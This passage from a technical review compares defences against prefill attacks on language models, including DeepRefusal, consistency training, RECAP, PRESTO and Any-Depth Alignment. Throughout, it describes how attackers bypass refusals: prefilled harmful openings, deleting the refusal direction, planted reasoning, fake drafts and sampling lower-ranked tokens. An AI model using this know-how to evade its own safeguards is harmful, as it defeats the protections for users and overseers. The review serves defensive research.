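Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, present DeepRefusal, which randomly removes the refusal direction during training. The method selects each layer with probability p, then selects each token within the selected layers with the same probability. At their preferred p of 0.5, the direction is missing from about a quarter of layer-token pairs. The model must still produce the refusal, so it learns to rebuild the signal from what is left.

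The training also used recovery examples with harmful openings of 20–25 tokens. The data contained 2,000 harmful items, 4,000 ordinary ones and 500 harmless requests that sound alarming. Training took about 45 minutes on a single processor. The table shows the success rates of prefill attacks after three kinds of training, all using the same data.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusals | Recovery examples | DeepRefusal |
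|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30.1% | 64.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 95.8% | 91.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 17.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

More training on ordinary refusals barely protected three of the models and made Llama-2 much easier to attack. Recovery examples again account for nearly all of the protection. When Xie and colleagues kept the random removal but left out the harmful openings, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 83.7% of the time, almost as often as with no defence.

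Randomly removing the refusal direction during training also helps against attackers who delete that direction from the model. Under this attack, the original Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 92.5% of requests, compared with 77.7% after recovery training alone and 0.2% after DeepRefusal. Llama-2 still gave harmful answers to 36.9% after DeepRefusal. Anyone with a model's weights can delete the direction, so the random removal is more useful for open-weight models than for hosted ones. It doesn't address attackers who retrain the model, which Xie and colleagues leave out of scope.

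They describe the loss of ability as minimal. That is fair for general knowledge, where Llama-3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.8 to 63.6. It is less fair for mathematics, where its GSM8K score fell from 75.4 to 72.4, and for conversation, where its MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94. The MT-Bench drop is 14%, more than three times the loss that the ChatBug researchers considered serious. Training on recovery examples alone lowered the score to 6.28, so about two thirds of the drop occurs without removing the refusal direction.

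Over-refusal was measured on 200 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, counting both direct and indirect refusals. On Llama-3, the rate was 39.5% with ordinary refusal training, 20.0% with recovery examples and 29.0% with DeepRefusal. On Mistral, the rates were 33.0%, 36.0% and 8.5%, respectively. No method was best on both models. On Llama-3, over-refusal rose from 20.0% to 49.5% as p, the strength of the intervention, increased from 0 to 1.

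### Matching the reply the model would have given

All these methods need a target refusal. Consistency training takes it from the model itself, by training the model to behave with a prefill as it would without one. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared four variants, which match either the output token probabilities, the activations passed from layer to layer, the attention weights, or the activations inside each layer's MLP, which processes each token separately.

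Only the first can work against prefills. The other three compare internal states at the prompt tokens, which both versions of the conversation share. As in Kwon's experiment, the prefill can't change those states, so they are identical in both versions and there is nothing to correct.

The output variant compares probabilities along the prefill instead. Let p be the original model's probabilities for the first token of its reply when there is no prefill, and qₜ the trained model's probabilities for the next token at position t of the prefill. For n positions, the loss is

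(1/n) × Σₜ D(p ‖ qₜ)

with D the KL divergence, as before. If the original model would open with "I" 98% of the time, training pushes "I" towards 98% at every point in the prefill. In effect this is Yuan and colleagues' "sorry" at every position, with the word supplied by the model. Gautam and colleagues also mix in a small amount of ordinary refusal training for stability.

Researchers used a model whose refusals had been disabled to help write 23 prefills for each harmful request in the ClearHarm dataset, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-IT on them. They tested the models on 50 pairs of requests and prefills based on AdvBench, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was a refusal or complied. They measured the prefill attack rate, which is the compliance rate with the prefill minus the rate without it.

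| What training matches | Attack rate, Llama | Attack rate, Gemma | MMLU, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52% | 36% | 59.4% |
| Output probabilities | 0% | 0% | 58.6% |
| Activations between layers | 50% | 80% | 50.6% |
| Attention weights | 46% | 36% | 58.6% |
| MLP activations and output probabilities | 0% | 0% | 59.2% |

Matching MLP activations alone damaged the model's coherence, so Gautam and colleagues combined it with the output variant. Matching the activations between layers more than doubled Gemma's attack rate and lowered the Llama model's MMLU score by almost nine points.

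A rate of 0% means only that the prefill added no compliance; the model may still have complied with some requests. Gemma complied with about half of the ClearHarm requests with no attack, and this training teaches the model to comply where the original model would. A test of only 50 could also easily miss an increase of five percentage points in compliance from the prefill. Gemma's rate before training is 36% here but 52% in another of the paper's tables.

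The loss of less than one point on MMLU suggests that the model kept most of its general knowledge, but MMLU can't show whether it still continues a harmless prefill such as "The answer is (". Training a model to ignore prefilled text could damage that ability.

### Demonstrations instead of training

A developer who can't retrain a model can put recovery examples in its prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Language models can pick up patterns from a few worked examples in their context, an ability called in-context learning. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, filled the prompt with harmful questions and replies that begin agreeably, then say "however" and refuse.

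They tested nine open models with six-token prefills. They used a fine-tuned language model to judge the replies and a separate keyword search to look for refusals. The table shows the fine-tuned judge's results for four of the models.

| Model and test set | No examples | Plain refusals | "However" refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, AdvBench | 91.3% | 86.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 22.9% | 22.3% | 1.0% |
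| Falcon-7B, AdvBench | 86.7% | 28.3% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B, AdvBench | 95.4% | 93.3% | 63.1% |
| Vicuna-13B, SORRY-Bench | 64.4% | 67.6% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SORRY-Bench | 42.0% | 51.6% | 37.3% |

Examples of plain refusals were mostly useless, which fits the idea that the model needs examples of switching from a harmful opening to a refusal. The "however" examples worked very well on AdvBench, except with Mistral, but much less well on the more varied requests in SORRY-Bench. Xue and colleagues report that how well the defence works often depends on how closely the examples resemble the request.

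The defence also weakened when the attacker added a second technique. With Vicuna-7B on a smaller test set, attacks succeeded 10% of the time with the prefill alone and 72% to 78% of the time when the request also contained one of three known jailbreak prompts. More examples helped up to a point, and eight seemed the best compromise between protection and prompt length.

The "no free lunch" in the title of Xue and colleagues' paper refers to over-refusal. Most of the models became much more likely to refuse harmless queries, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. They blame the pretraining data, which they think contains too few texts that start by agreeing and then switch to disagreeing. The models may also be copying the refusals, since every example in the prompt ends in one. Adding examples in which a cooperative opening leads to a helpful answer would test this.

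A hosting company can add examples to every prompt today, though this makes the prompts longer, and can remove them just as easily if customers complain. Anyone running a model with open weights can leave the examples out.

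## Whether trained refusal holds in harder cases

Recovery examples cut the success rate of prefill attacks to a few per cent in many of the experiments so far. Most of those experiments used openings of 40 tokens or fewer, often similar to the ones in the training data, and the software picked each next token in the ordinary way. An attacker can use longer openings, use ones unlike the training data, or change how the software picks tokens.

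"Deep" refusal can mean at least four things. A model might still refuse hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer. It might refuse after openings unlike any in its training. It might rank every harmful next token far down its list of candidates, not just below a refusal. A model that reasons before it answers might reject harmful reasoning that someone else has planted. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, so each needs its own test.

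### Hundreds of tokens into an answer

Testing deep prefills requires long harmful answers, which well-trained models rarely write. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues got them from a GPT model they had deliberately misaligned using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The model answered every harmful request in four test sets, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. For a prefill of depth d, the researchers placed the first d tokens of an answer at the start of another model's reply, let that model continue, and searched its next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases.

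After 25 tokens of a harmful reply, refusal on AdvBench fell from almost 100% to below 10% in models including gpt-oss, which was a recent release at the time. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B refused after 500 tokens, with and without recovery training.

| Test set | Original model | Recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% |
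| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 61.3% |

The recovery-trained model was produced with Qi and colleagues' recipe, which uses openings of at most 100 tokens. The training therefore carried over to prefills five times as long, but the model still failed to refuse about half of them. Over-refusal did not visibly increase, as the model refused 12.8% of XSTest prompts, against 14.0% for the original. Gemma may be a favourable case, because Zhang and colleagues found that recovery-trained models refuse about 40% of the time overall at this prefill length, and that the rate falls steadily as the prefill grows.

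They describe the result as an arms race, in which training moves the point of failure deeper into the reply and the attacker then writes a longer prefill. That is a fair description of this recipe, but it may not apply to *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, whose training examples switch to a refusal at any point in the harmful answer. The comparison doesn't include a model trained that way.

Claude Sonnet 4 also did poorly, refusing less than 25% of AdvBench requests after a 100-token prefill, although Zhang and colleagues regarded it as strongly trained against prefills. The result dates from October 2025 and is weak evidence about current Claude models. Outside researchers can't easily repeat the test on these models because Anthropic's API no longer accepts prefills for them.

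As explained earlier, a short window and a search for stock phrases can both miss a refusal, so these models are probably somewhat safer than the figures suggest. The attack is also a little artificial. Anyone who already has a model that writes 3,500-token harmful answers has little reason to attack a second one, unless the second is more capable and could finish a part that the first got wrong. The test is more useful for measuring whether a model can stop partway through a harmful reply, whoever wrote the text so far. The next section describes Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, a check that runs during generation.

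### Openings the model has not seen

A developer can cover longer prefills by training on them. New wording is harder to cover, because an attacker can always write an opening that the developer didn't think of.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, from February 2026, provides an extreme test, since its training data contain no harmful openings at all. The method aims to give a model several independent ways to refuse. In each of ten rounds, the researchers find a direction in the activations whose removal stops the model refusing. They then remove that direction, along with every direction from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse anyway. If u₁ to uₖ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the ones found so far, the removal is

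a′ = a − (u₁ · a)u₁ − … − (uₖ · a)uₖ

which extends the formula given earlier for a single direction. The model has to build its next refusal signal from whatever remains.

The researchers then prefilled replies to 200 harmful requests with the first 5 to 25 tokens of a cooperative opening. The average attack success rate across five models and all lengths fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was 5.5% or lower at every length for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. It stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama-3-8B, which accounts for about four fifths of the remaining average.

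Llama-3-8B was also the model on which the method worked best against jailbreak prompts. The average success rate of six such attacks fell from 10.9% to 0.5%, and removing all ten directions from the finished model raised attack success on plain harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. Having several independent refusal signals at the start of a reply evidently doesn't guarantee that any of them will work later in the reply. The researchers accept that some models may still need training on prefills.

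They report that their models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts, but that figure averages XSTest with ordinary instructions, which models seldom refuse. On XSTest alone, the average over-refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 20.4%. Llama-2-7B's rate rose from 28% to 54%, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 6% to 4%. Each model was tested on only 50 XSTest prompts, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

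In the same comparison, recovery training had much worse side effects than Qi and colleagues found. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74% for Llama-3-8B, and its MT-Bench score fell from 6.4 to 3.8. Gemma-2-9B refused no XSTest prompts before or after the training, but the average success rate of attacks on it fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%. The effect of the same type of training data apparently varies widely between models.

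A developer who does train on openings can hold some back for the test. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, a paper from November 2026, did this as part of a defence against abliteration, a permanent edit to a model's weights that deletes its refusal direction. To spoil the attacker's estimate of that direction, INSEP trains the model so that its activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap along it. For the activations' positions along the direction, the training reduces

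d = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

If the means are 3 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, d is 4. If training moves the means to 2.1 and 1.9, d falls to 0.04, and the attacker's estimate contains almost no information about refusal. Other terms in the training objective keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

One of those terms is a form of recovery training. It uses 86 cooperative openings, from formal to terse, some laid out as lists, headings or code, and draws a new one for each request at every training step. The test openings come from a separate set with two layouts. A classifier scores each reply for harm from 0 to 1, so the results below are not attack success rates. The table includes three rival defences. ReFAT trains a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is removed, ART trains it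 to withstand abliteration, and LAT trains it to resist giving harmful answers when its activations are disturbed to provoke them.

| Defence | Harm after a prefill, average of eight models | Harm after a prefill, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.339 | 0.101 |
| INSEP | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| INSEP without training openings | Not tested | 0.062 |
| ReFAT | 0.503 | 0.532 |
| ReFAT with training openings added | Not tested | 0.199 |
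| ART | 0.286 | 0.302 |
| LAT | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Training on one set of harmful openings helped against the other, cutting the harm score by about two thirds for both INSEP and ReFAT. But ReFAT had made Qwen2.5-7B five times more harmful after a prefill than it was with no defence, and adding the openings only partly reversed this increase. ART already trains on harmful openings, yet its Qwen model's harm score was still three times that of the undefended model. Training on such openings therefore doesn't guarantee protection, and a defence built for one attack can make a model more vulnerable to another.

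LAT's near-zero scores are partly misleading because LAT also made models refuse more harmless prompts. On Llama-3.2-1B, the trained model refused 87% of them. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was a more reasonable 8.1%, up from 5.1%, though about one reply in six failed to answer the question. INSEP's rate was 6.4% on Qwen2.5-7B but 21.7% on Phi-4, while no undefended model in the study refused more than 10.3% of harmless prompts.

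All the openings in this test, old and new, are short and agreeable. To get more variety, Gautam and colleagues based the openings in their consistency training on the types of prefill that Struppek and colleagues had catalogued. A stricter test would leave a whole type, such as relocated requests, out of training and check whether the model still refuses against that type.

### What ranks just below the refusal

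In every test so far, the software chose tokens in the usual way, which favours the most likely ones. If a refusal is the most likely continuation, the model normally refuses. But the model also ranks every other token, and the second most likely one may lead to a harmful reply.

Suppose that after a harmful opening, three tokens that would continue the answer have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, and the token that begins a refusal has 0.001. Recovery training raises the refusing token's score until its probability is 0.97. If nothing else changes, the other tokens shrink in proportion:

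| Next token | Before training | After training | Rank after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins a refusal | 0.001 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Continues the answer, first option | 0.60 | 0.018 | 2 |
| Continues the answer, second option | 0.20 | 0.006 | 3 |
| Continues the answer, third option | 0.10 | 0.003 | 4 |

A language model may have more than 100,000 tokens to choose from, so second to fourth place is very high.

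The training objective does little to change this order. Its loss at this token is now −ln 0.97, or about 0.03, so even a perfect refusal could lower it only by that amount. Training pushes down a wrong token's score in proportion to the token's probability, so the push on the first harmful option has fallen from 0.60 to 0.018, about a thirtieth of its starting value. Because of shallow alignment, harmful tokens also tend to start near the top of the order.

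In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) measure the margin in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. At the first token of the reply, they subtract the highest logit among cooperative tokens from the highest among refusing tokens. If the gap is g, the refusing token is e^g times as likely as the cooperative one. The example above has a gap of about 4, which makes the refusing token 54 times as likely. Li and Liu found that safety training widened the gap on at least 97.5% of harmful prompts in three model families. A wider gap makes a refusal more likely, but it doesn't determine how many harmful tokens come next on the list.

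This hardly matters under ordinary sampling. If the model had a 3% chance of continuing at each of ten successive tokens, it would continue through all ten about six times in ten million billion attempts. But a person who runs open weights controls how tokens are picked and doesn't have to follow the model's probabilities. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that harmful continuations often remain among the 20 likeliest tokens in recovery-trained models, so someone who skips the refusals can still extract harmful content.

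The paper's remedy is to match the whole order of candidates, as far as possible, to the order that the refusal data imply. It does this indirectly, through the model's attention. The method, called PRESTO, adds a penalty to recovery training for attention to the harmful opening. In outline, training minimises

L = recovery loss + λ × attention to the harmful opening

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the opening has little influence on what follows, the full list of next tokens should look more like the one at the start of an ordinary refusal.

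Kwon's experiments make this plausible, since blocking attention to a prefill removed much of the harmful content but restored few refusals. PRESTO's recovery examples also train the model in what to write instead.

Across three open models, PRESTO improved the average StrongREJECT score, a measure of how much harmful help a reply gives, by up to 4.7 times under this attack. This ratio doesn't show how safe the models became. For example, a fall from 0.47 to 0.10 and a fall from 0.094 to 0.02 are both improvements of 4.7 times, but the final score is five times as high in the first case.

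As with consistency training, a developer should check that the model still continues harmless prefills, because it might learn to ignore all prefills. Token rank matters much less for a hosted model whose provider controls sampling, so the method may not be worth that risk there.

### Planted reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the final answer, and an attacker can insert text there. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how far such text steers a model. They took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning about a harmful request, placed them at the start of another model's reasoning, and let it continue to a final answer. GPT-4o judged the answers to 313 requests from StrongREJECT. Most of the models were small ones that DeepSeek had trained on output from its R1 model. Among these, the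 least safe was a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the safest was a 32-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Safe answers, own reasoning | Safe answers, reasoning begun by the 1.5B model | Safe answers, reasoning begun by the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Qwen-14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek Qwen-32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

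The planted reasoning made some models safer and others less safe. The 32B model lost more than half its safe answers, even though it was the safest DeepSeek model. Qwen3-4B did worse even with the 32B model's reasoning, which was less careful than Qwen3-4B's own. These models seem to follow the reasoning they receive more than they evaluate it.

Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, trains a model to disagree with reasoning planted at the start of its own. For harmful requests, the planted text comes from a poorly aligned model. For harmless requests that sound alarming, it comes from an overcautious model that is heading for a refusal. The model being trained writes the rest, and the training rewards only the final answer. To earn the reward, the model has to abandon the planted reasoning in both cases, so it can't succeed by always becoming more cautious.

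The method uses reinforcement learning, and its arithmetic shows why planting the text helps. The model writes a group of answers to each request, and training compares their rewards. An answer with reward R gets the weight

A = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose six of eight answers are safe and earn 1, while two are harmful and earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so training gives each safe answer a weight of 0.58, which makes it more likely, and each harmful one a weight of −1.73, which makes it less likely. If all eight answers are safe, their scores are equal and the procedure discards the request, so a model that already refuses a request learns nothing more from it. Planted reasoning makes some answers harmful again. It also addresses the problem Young identified in ordinary training, where harmful openings are too rare to have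 much effect. The weights apply only to what the model writes itself, so it doesn't learn to produce the planted text.

The researchers trained two DeepSeek models on 5,000 requests, made up of 1,000 harmful ones, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Safety was on average 12.3% higher on plain harmful requests and 21.0% higher on jailbreaks than with the same reinforcement learning without planted text. Helpfulness on the over-refusal tests was 7.8% higher. When the researchers also planted harmful reasoning in the test, RECAP's safety score was 24% higher than any other method's.

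The planted text in that test came from a different model than the text in training, though both models were from the DeepSeek Qwen family. Peng and colleagues report that the protection also worked against text from other families. It held against two attacks designed with the defence in mind, one that replaces the model's entire reasoning and one that keeps planting new text after the model has recovered. However, RECAP started from models with weak safety training, which had plenty of room to improve. A model like Qwen3-4B, which already answered safely 95% of the time when using its own reasoning, would gain less on ordinary requests.

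A RECAP model takes about as much compute to run as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, because its reasoning is about as long. It scored higher than the ordinarily trained model on two sets of mathematics problems and matched it on a third. RECAP adds work during training, when the developer needs one model that reasons unsafely and another that refuses too readily. The developer also has to choose how many requests get planted text and how long that text should be, and both choices involve a trade-off between safety and avoiding over-refusal.

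### Drafting an answer and then checking it

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fixes the form of the model's reasoning in advance, whereas RECAP leaves it to the model. The model first summarises the answer it would give in one to five sentences, even if the request is harmful. It then checks the summary against a set of safety policies, and finally answers or refuses. The user sees only this final response. The summary is meant to reveal harm that a disguised request may hide.

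This resembles a recovery example in which the model writes the harmful opening itself, so unlike ordinary recovery training, it has to teach the model to write harmful text, or at least to summarise it. The training set contains about 80,000 examples, with harmful answers from a model that has no safety training. In a smaller test, 500 examples gave similar protection.

The share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 50.1% to 90.5% across seven kinds of jailbreak and plain harmful requests. A second version, which adds rewards for safe drafts and safe answers, reached 99.3%. Llama Guard both scored the replies and supplied the safety rewards, which favours the second version, but two other judges gave that version similarly high scores.

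An attacker who knows the format can supply an empty fake draft, so the check has nothing to find. Cao and colleagues added such drafts to plain harmful requests and to three kinds of jailbreak.

| Request | Safe replies | Safe replies with the fake draft |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| PAIR, written against a GPT model | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| PAP | 96.8% | 95.9% |
| DeepInception | 99.4% | 97.8% |
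| Average | 96.3% | 92.7% |

The average share of unsafe replies doubled from 3.7% to 7.4%, although Cao and colleagues emphasise that this is a fall in safety of only 3.7 percentage points. Against PAIR, which uses one model to rewrite requests until they work on another, the share rose from 10% to 22%. The test may also be easier to resist than a real prefill. Cao and colleagues suggest blocking user messages that contain the format's markers, which implies that the fake draft was in the user's turn. A draft in the model's own turn could be more convincing.

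The training lowered over-refusal on XSTest from 6.4% to 2.8%, and to 0.8% with the added rewards. It also reduced general ability somewhat. Llama's average over tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell from 61.9% to 59.8%, and to 57.6% with the rewards. Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from 78.0% to 75.5%, or to 76.1% with the rewards.

Drafting also slows the model on ordinary questions. The Qwen model took 77 seconds on a set of mathematics problems instead of 58. On harmful requests the trained model was faster, at 46 seconds instead of 177, because a refusal is shorter than a full harmful answer. A variant that learns to skip the draft for normal questions took 62 seconds on the mathematics problems. For the Llama model, this variant's average safety was 95.0%, compared with 96.3% for the standard version.

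The draft creates a new risk because the basic version has learned to summarise a harmful answer before refusing to give it. A hosted service can hide the draft, but anyone who runs the weights can read it. Even a few sentences might include the one fact an attacker wanted. Cao and colleagues report that the version with added rewards writes safe drafts under several jailbreaks, so it is the better choice if the developer plans to publish the weights.

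## Checking for harm while the reply is being written

A company that hosts a model can use software to check the reply repeatedly as the model writes it and end the reply if a check detects harm, so it doesn't have to rely on the model to stop itself. Recovery training tends to fail against longer prefills, but repeated checks leave an attacker little to gain from writing one. The main drawbacks are that the checks need extra computation and that false alarms cut short harmless replies.

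### Why a check of the prompt can miss a prefill

A check that reads only the user's message gives the same result with or without a prefill. Such a check is enough when the message plainly states a harmful request, since Kwon's probe separated such requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. But it isn't enough when the message is ambiguous or the attacker has moved the incriminating part of the request into the reply.

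Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's activations on harmful and harmless conversations. The two groups overlapped at the end of the prompt but separated further into the reply, as long as the researchers read the activations at a suitable token. An ambiguous prompt, such as a request for a story, may or may not lead to instructions for a weapon, but this is usually clear from the text after a few hundred tokens.

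Subhadip Mitra, an independent researcher, offers a more general argument about defences that compare activations with a harmless reference. As Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, describes them, these defences intervene only if

similarity(h, R) < τ

where h is the model's current activation, R the harmless reference and τ a threshold. A cooperative prefill could make the activation just before the model starts writing look like ordinary helpfulness. The similarity then stays above τ and the defence does nothing.

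This is true almost by definition, because a detector doesn't flag activations that it scores as harmless. The argument doesn't show that prefills have this effect in real models. It also applies to a detector that runs at every generated token, so it isn't by itself a reason to check the reply rather than the prompt.

In June 2026, Mitra tried to supply the missing evidence and proposed a remedy called response-time probing. A linear probe scores the average activations over the first five tokens that the model writes after the prefill, and the software halts the reply if the score exceeds 0.5. The tests covered seven models, mostly with 40 prompts per attack, and included runs of 200 prompts on two of them. The paper reported that none of the 40 prefill attacks on each model succeeded.

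In November 2026 Mitra reported in a note added to the paper that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported, including the weakness of the prompt-based defences and the success of the probe. Only the theoretical argument remains. Even with correct code, zero successes in 40 would have been compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Experimental evidence for checking during generation therefore has to come from other work.

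### Any-Depth Alignment, step by step

In safety training, a refusal nearly always comes straight after the assistant header. Zhang and colleagues argue that the header's tokens therefore come to encode whether the model should refuse. They found that inserting a second header in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse, as if the reply were just beginning. Their defence, Any-Depth Alignment, inserts such a header to trigger the refusal.

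The software pauses the reply at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It copies the conversation so far into a side branch, which the user never sees, and adds the assistant header at the end. Processing the copy takes little computation because the software reuses the model's results for the earlier tokens.

In one version of the method, the model then writes a lookahead of up to 20 tokens after the new header, in a side branch. If the lookahead contains a refusal, the software sends it to the user and ends the reply. Otherwise, the software deletes the branch and the original reply continues. For example, if the model is halfway through explaining why ants belong to Formicidae, the branch contains a harmless question, half an explanation and the new header. The model has nothing to refuse, so the explanation continues.

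The other version skips the writing. The software passes the header through the model once and takes the activations a at a single header token in a single layer. In Llama-3.1's header, this is the token for the word "assistant". A linear probe with learned weights w and b turns them into a probability:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

If the probability is too high, the software stops the reply. Neither version changes the model's weights. The checks don't depend on how far into the reply the pause comes, because each one recreates the position where safety training was strongest.

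To train the probe, Zhang and colleagues took about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, cut each reply at 500 tokens, and inserted a header every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 training examples. On conversations outside the training set, the probe was more than 99.5% accurate in every model family they tried. A probe on the last ordinary token of the reply did consistently worse, so the header seems to matter. In a Gemma-2 model, features associated with refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful answer, then became active on the inserted header.

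The harmful replies in the probe's training data came from the GPT model that the researchers had deliberately misaligned, and the harmless ones came from other sources. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise that model's style, which may have helped it in the main test, where the same model wrote the prefills. Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the probe's success, because it also stopped most of the harmful replies that other models wrote themselves in response to jailbreak prompts, and it worked against another model's prefills in the retest described below.

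The lookahead version doesn't need access to activations, so Zhang and colleagues could try it on Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API. They imitated the header by following the prefill with a second assistant message that contained only the word "assistant". On deep prefills, this raised the refusal rate from between 0% and 15% to at least 90%.

### Comparison with self-reflection and guard models

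A provider has two established alternatives, self-reflection and guard models. In self-reflection, the software asks the model whether its previous response was harmful. A guard model is a separate classifier that reads the conversation and decides whether to block it. Zhang and colleagues compared these with both versions of their method on Gemma-2-9B. The first two columns of figures show how often each check stopped a 500-token harmful prefill. Without any check, the model refused at most 1.3% of the time. The last two columns show how often each check stopped harmless replies.

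| Check | AdvBench, stopped | HEx-PHI, stopped | MMLU, false alarms | XSTest, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 99.2% | 95.0% | 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 94.6% | 93.0% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 99.6% | 95.6% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Header and lookahead | 90.8% | 79.2% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Header and probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The probe stopped nearly 100% of prefills at every depth up to 2,500 tokens, five times the length of the replies in its training data. Its false alarm rate on six other benign tests, including mathematics and programming, ranged from 0% to 1.8%.

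The lookahead works only as well as the model's own safety training. It did poorly on a DeepSeek model that seldom writes refusals, though the probe still found a clear signal in that model's activations. Self-reflection failed on reasoning models, which need to write at length before giving a useful answer.

The XSTest column counts only the replies that a check stopped. Gemma refused 14.0% of the XSTest prompts without any check, so a user of the protected model would see about 14% of them refused, with very few of those refusals caused by the probe.

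One test used 50 AdvBench requests and four kinds of jailbreak prompt, where the attacker writes only the user's message. The guard model Granite Guardian let fewer attacks through than the probe on four of five models, while another guard model, Llama Guard 4, let more through on all five. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate was 95.0% with no defence, 9.5% with Llama Guard 4, 5.0% with the probe and 0.0% with Granite Guardian. Each defence checked the reply every 25 tokens, and an attack counted as stopped if any check flagged it, so the scoring favours a guard that raises many alarms. The probe's clearer advantages are that it raises few false alarms and needs little computation.

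For a reply of 10,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds per check and 938 megabytes of extra memory. The probe took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes at any reply length, roughly what generating one more token takes. The guard's figures assume that it rereads the whole reply at each check. A guard that stores its earlier results, as Anthropic's classifier does, avoids much of that work. The lookahead requires more computation than the probe because, at 20 tokens for every 100 in the reply, the model may generate up to a fifth more text.

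The interval between checks also determines how much harmful text can reach the user. With a check every 100 tokens, a user watching the reply appear could read up to 100 harmful tokens before it stops. More frequent checks reduce that number but give the probe more chances to make a mistake.

### The retest

In November 2026 Yang and colleagues retested Any-Depth Alignment to compare it with their own defence, J-Anchor, and it again worked well against prefills. The prefills were 500-token openings written by a modified Gemma-3 model. Without a defence, three models continued them harmfully at least 83% of the time. With the probe, the attack success rate was at most 0.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0% to 5.0% for Qwen3.5-4B, and 6.9% to 8.9% for Gemma-4-E4B.

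The over-refusal results differed greatly from the original ones. On the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, the protected Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.4%, Qwen3.5-4B 40.8% and Gemma-4-E4B 60.4%. These figures come from WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals. Yang and colleagues also used a general language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as a second judge, which labelled far fewer replies as refusals.

| Model | WildGuard, no check | WildGuard, with probe | DeepSeek, no check | DeepSeek, with probe |
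|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 8.4% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 21.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% | 40.8% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 12.0% | 60.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |

With DeepSeek as the judge, the probe adds almost no refusals except on Gemma 4, where it raises the refusal rate by 3.6 percentage points. With WildGuard as the judge, it adds enough refusals to make two of the models hard to use. The judges may disagree because the probe cuts replies short, and each judge must then classify half of a helpful answer as a refusal or not. Reading the stopped replies and recording when the probe fired would show whether the judges treated these fragments differently.

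The mathematics results, which don't depend on a judge of refusals, suggest that some of the false alarms are real. On 100 school problems from GSM8K, the probe left Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy unchanged at 84%, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 94% to 86% and Gemma-4-E4B's from 94% to 85%. On harder problems from MATH500, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 92% to 80%. But in the original study, the probe raised no false alarms on GSM8K with Gemma-2-9B.

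The choice of model may explain part of the difference. Llama-3.1-8B gave good results in both studies, while Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are newer and have different internal designs. They also had no published probe, so Yang and colleagues trained one for each with the original code. The results can't separate the effect of the new models from that of the new probes, which may have needed a different layer or header token. Qwen3-8B had a published probe, but WildGuard still found five times as many refusals with the probe as without it.

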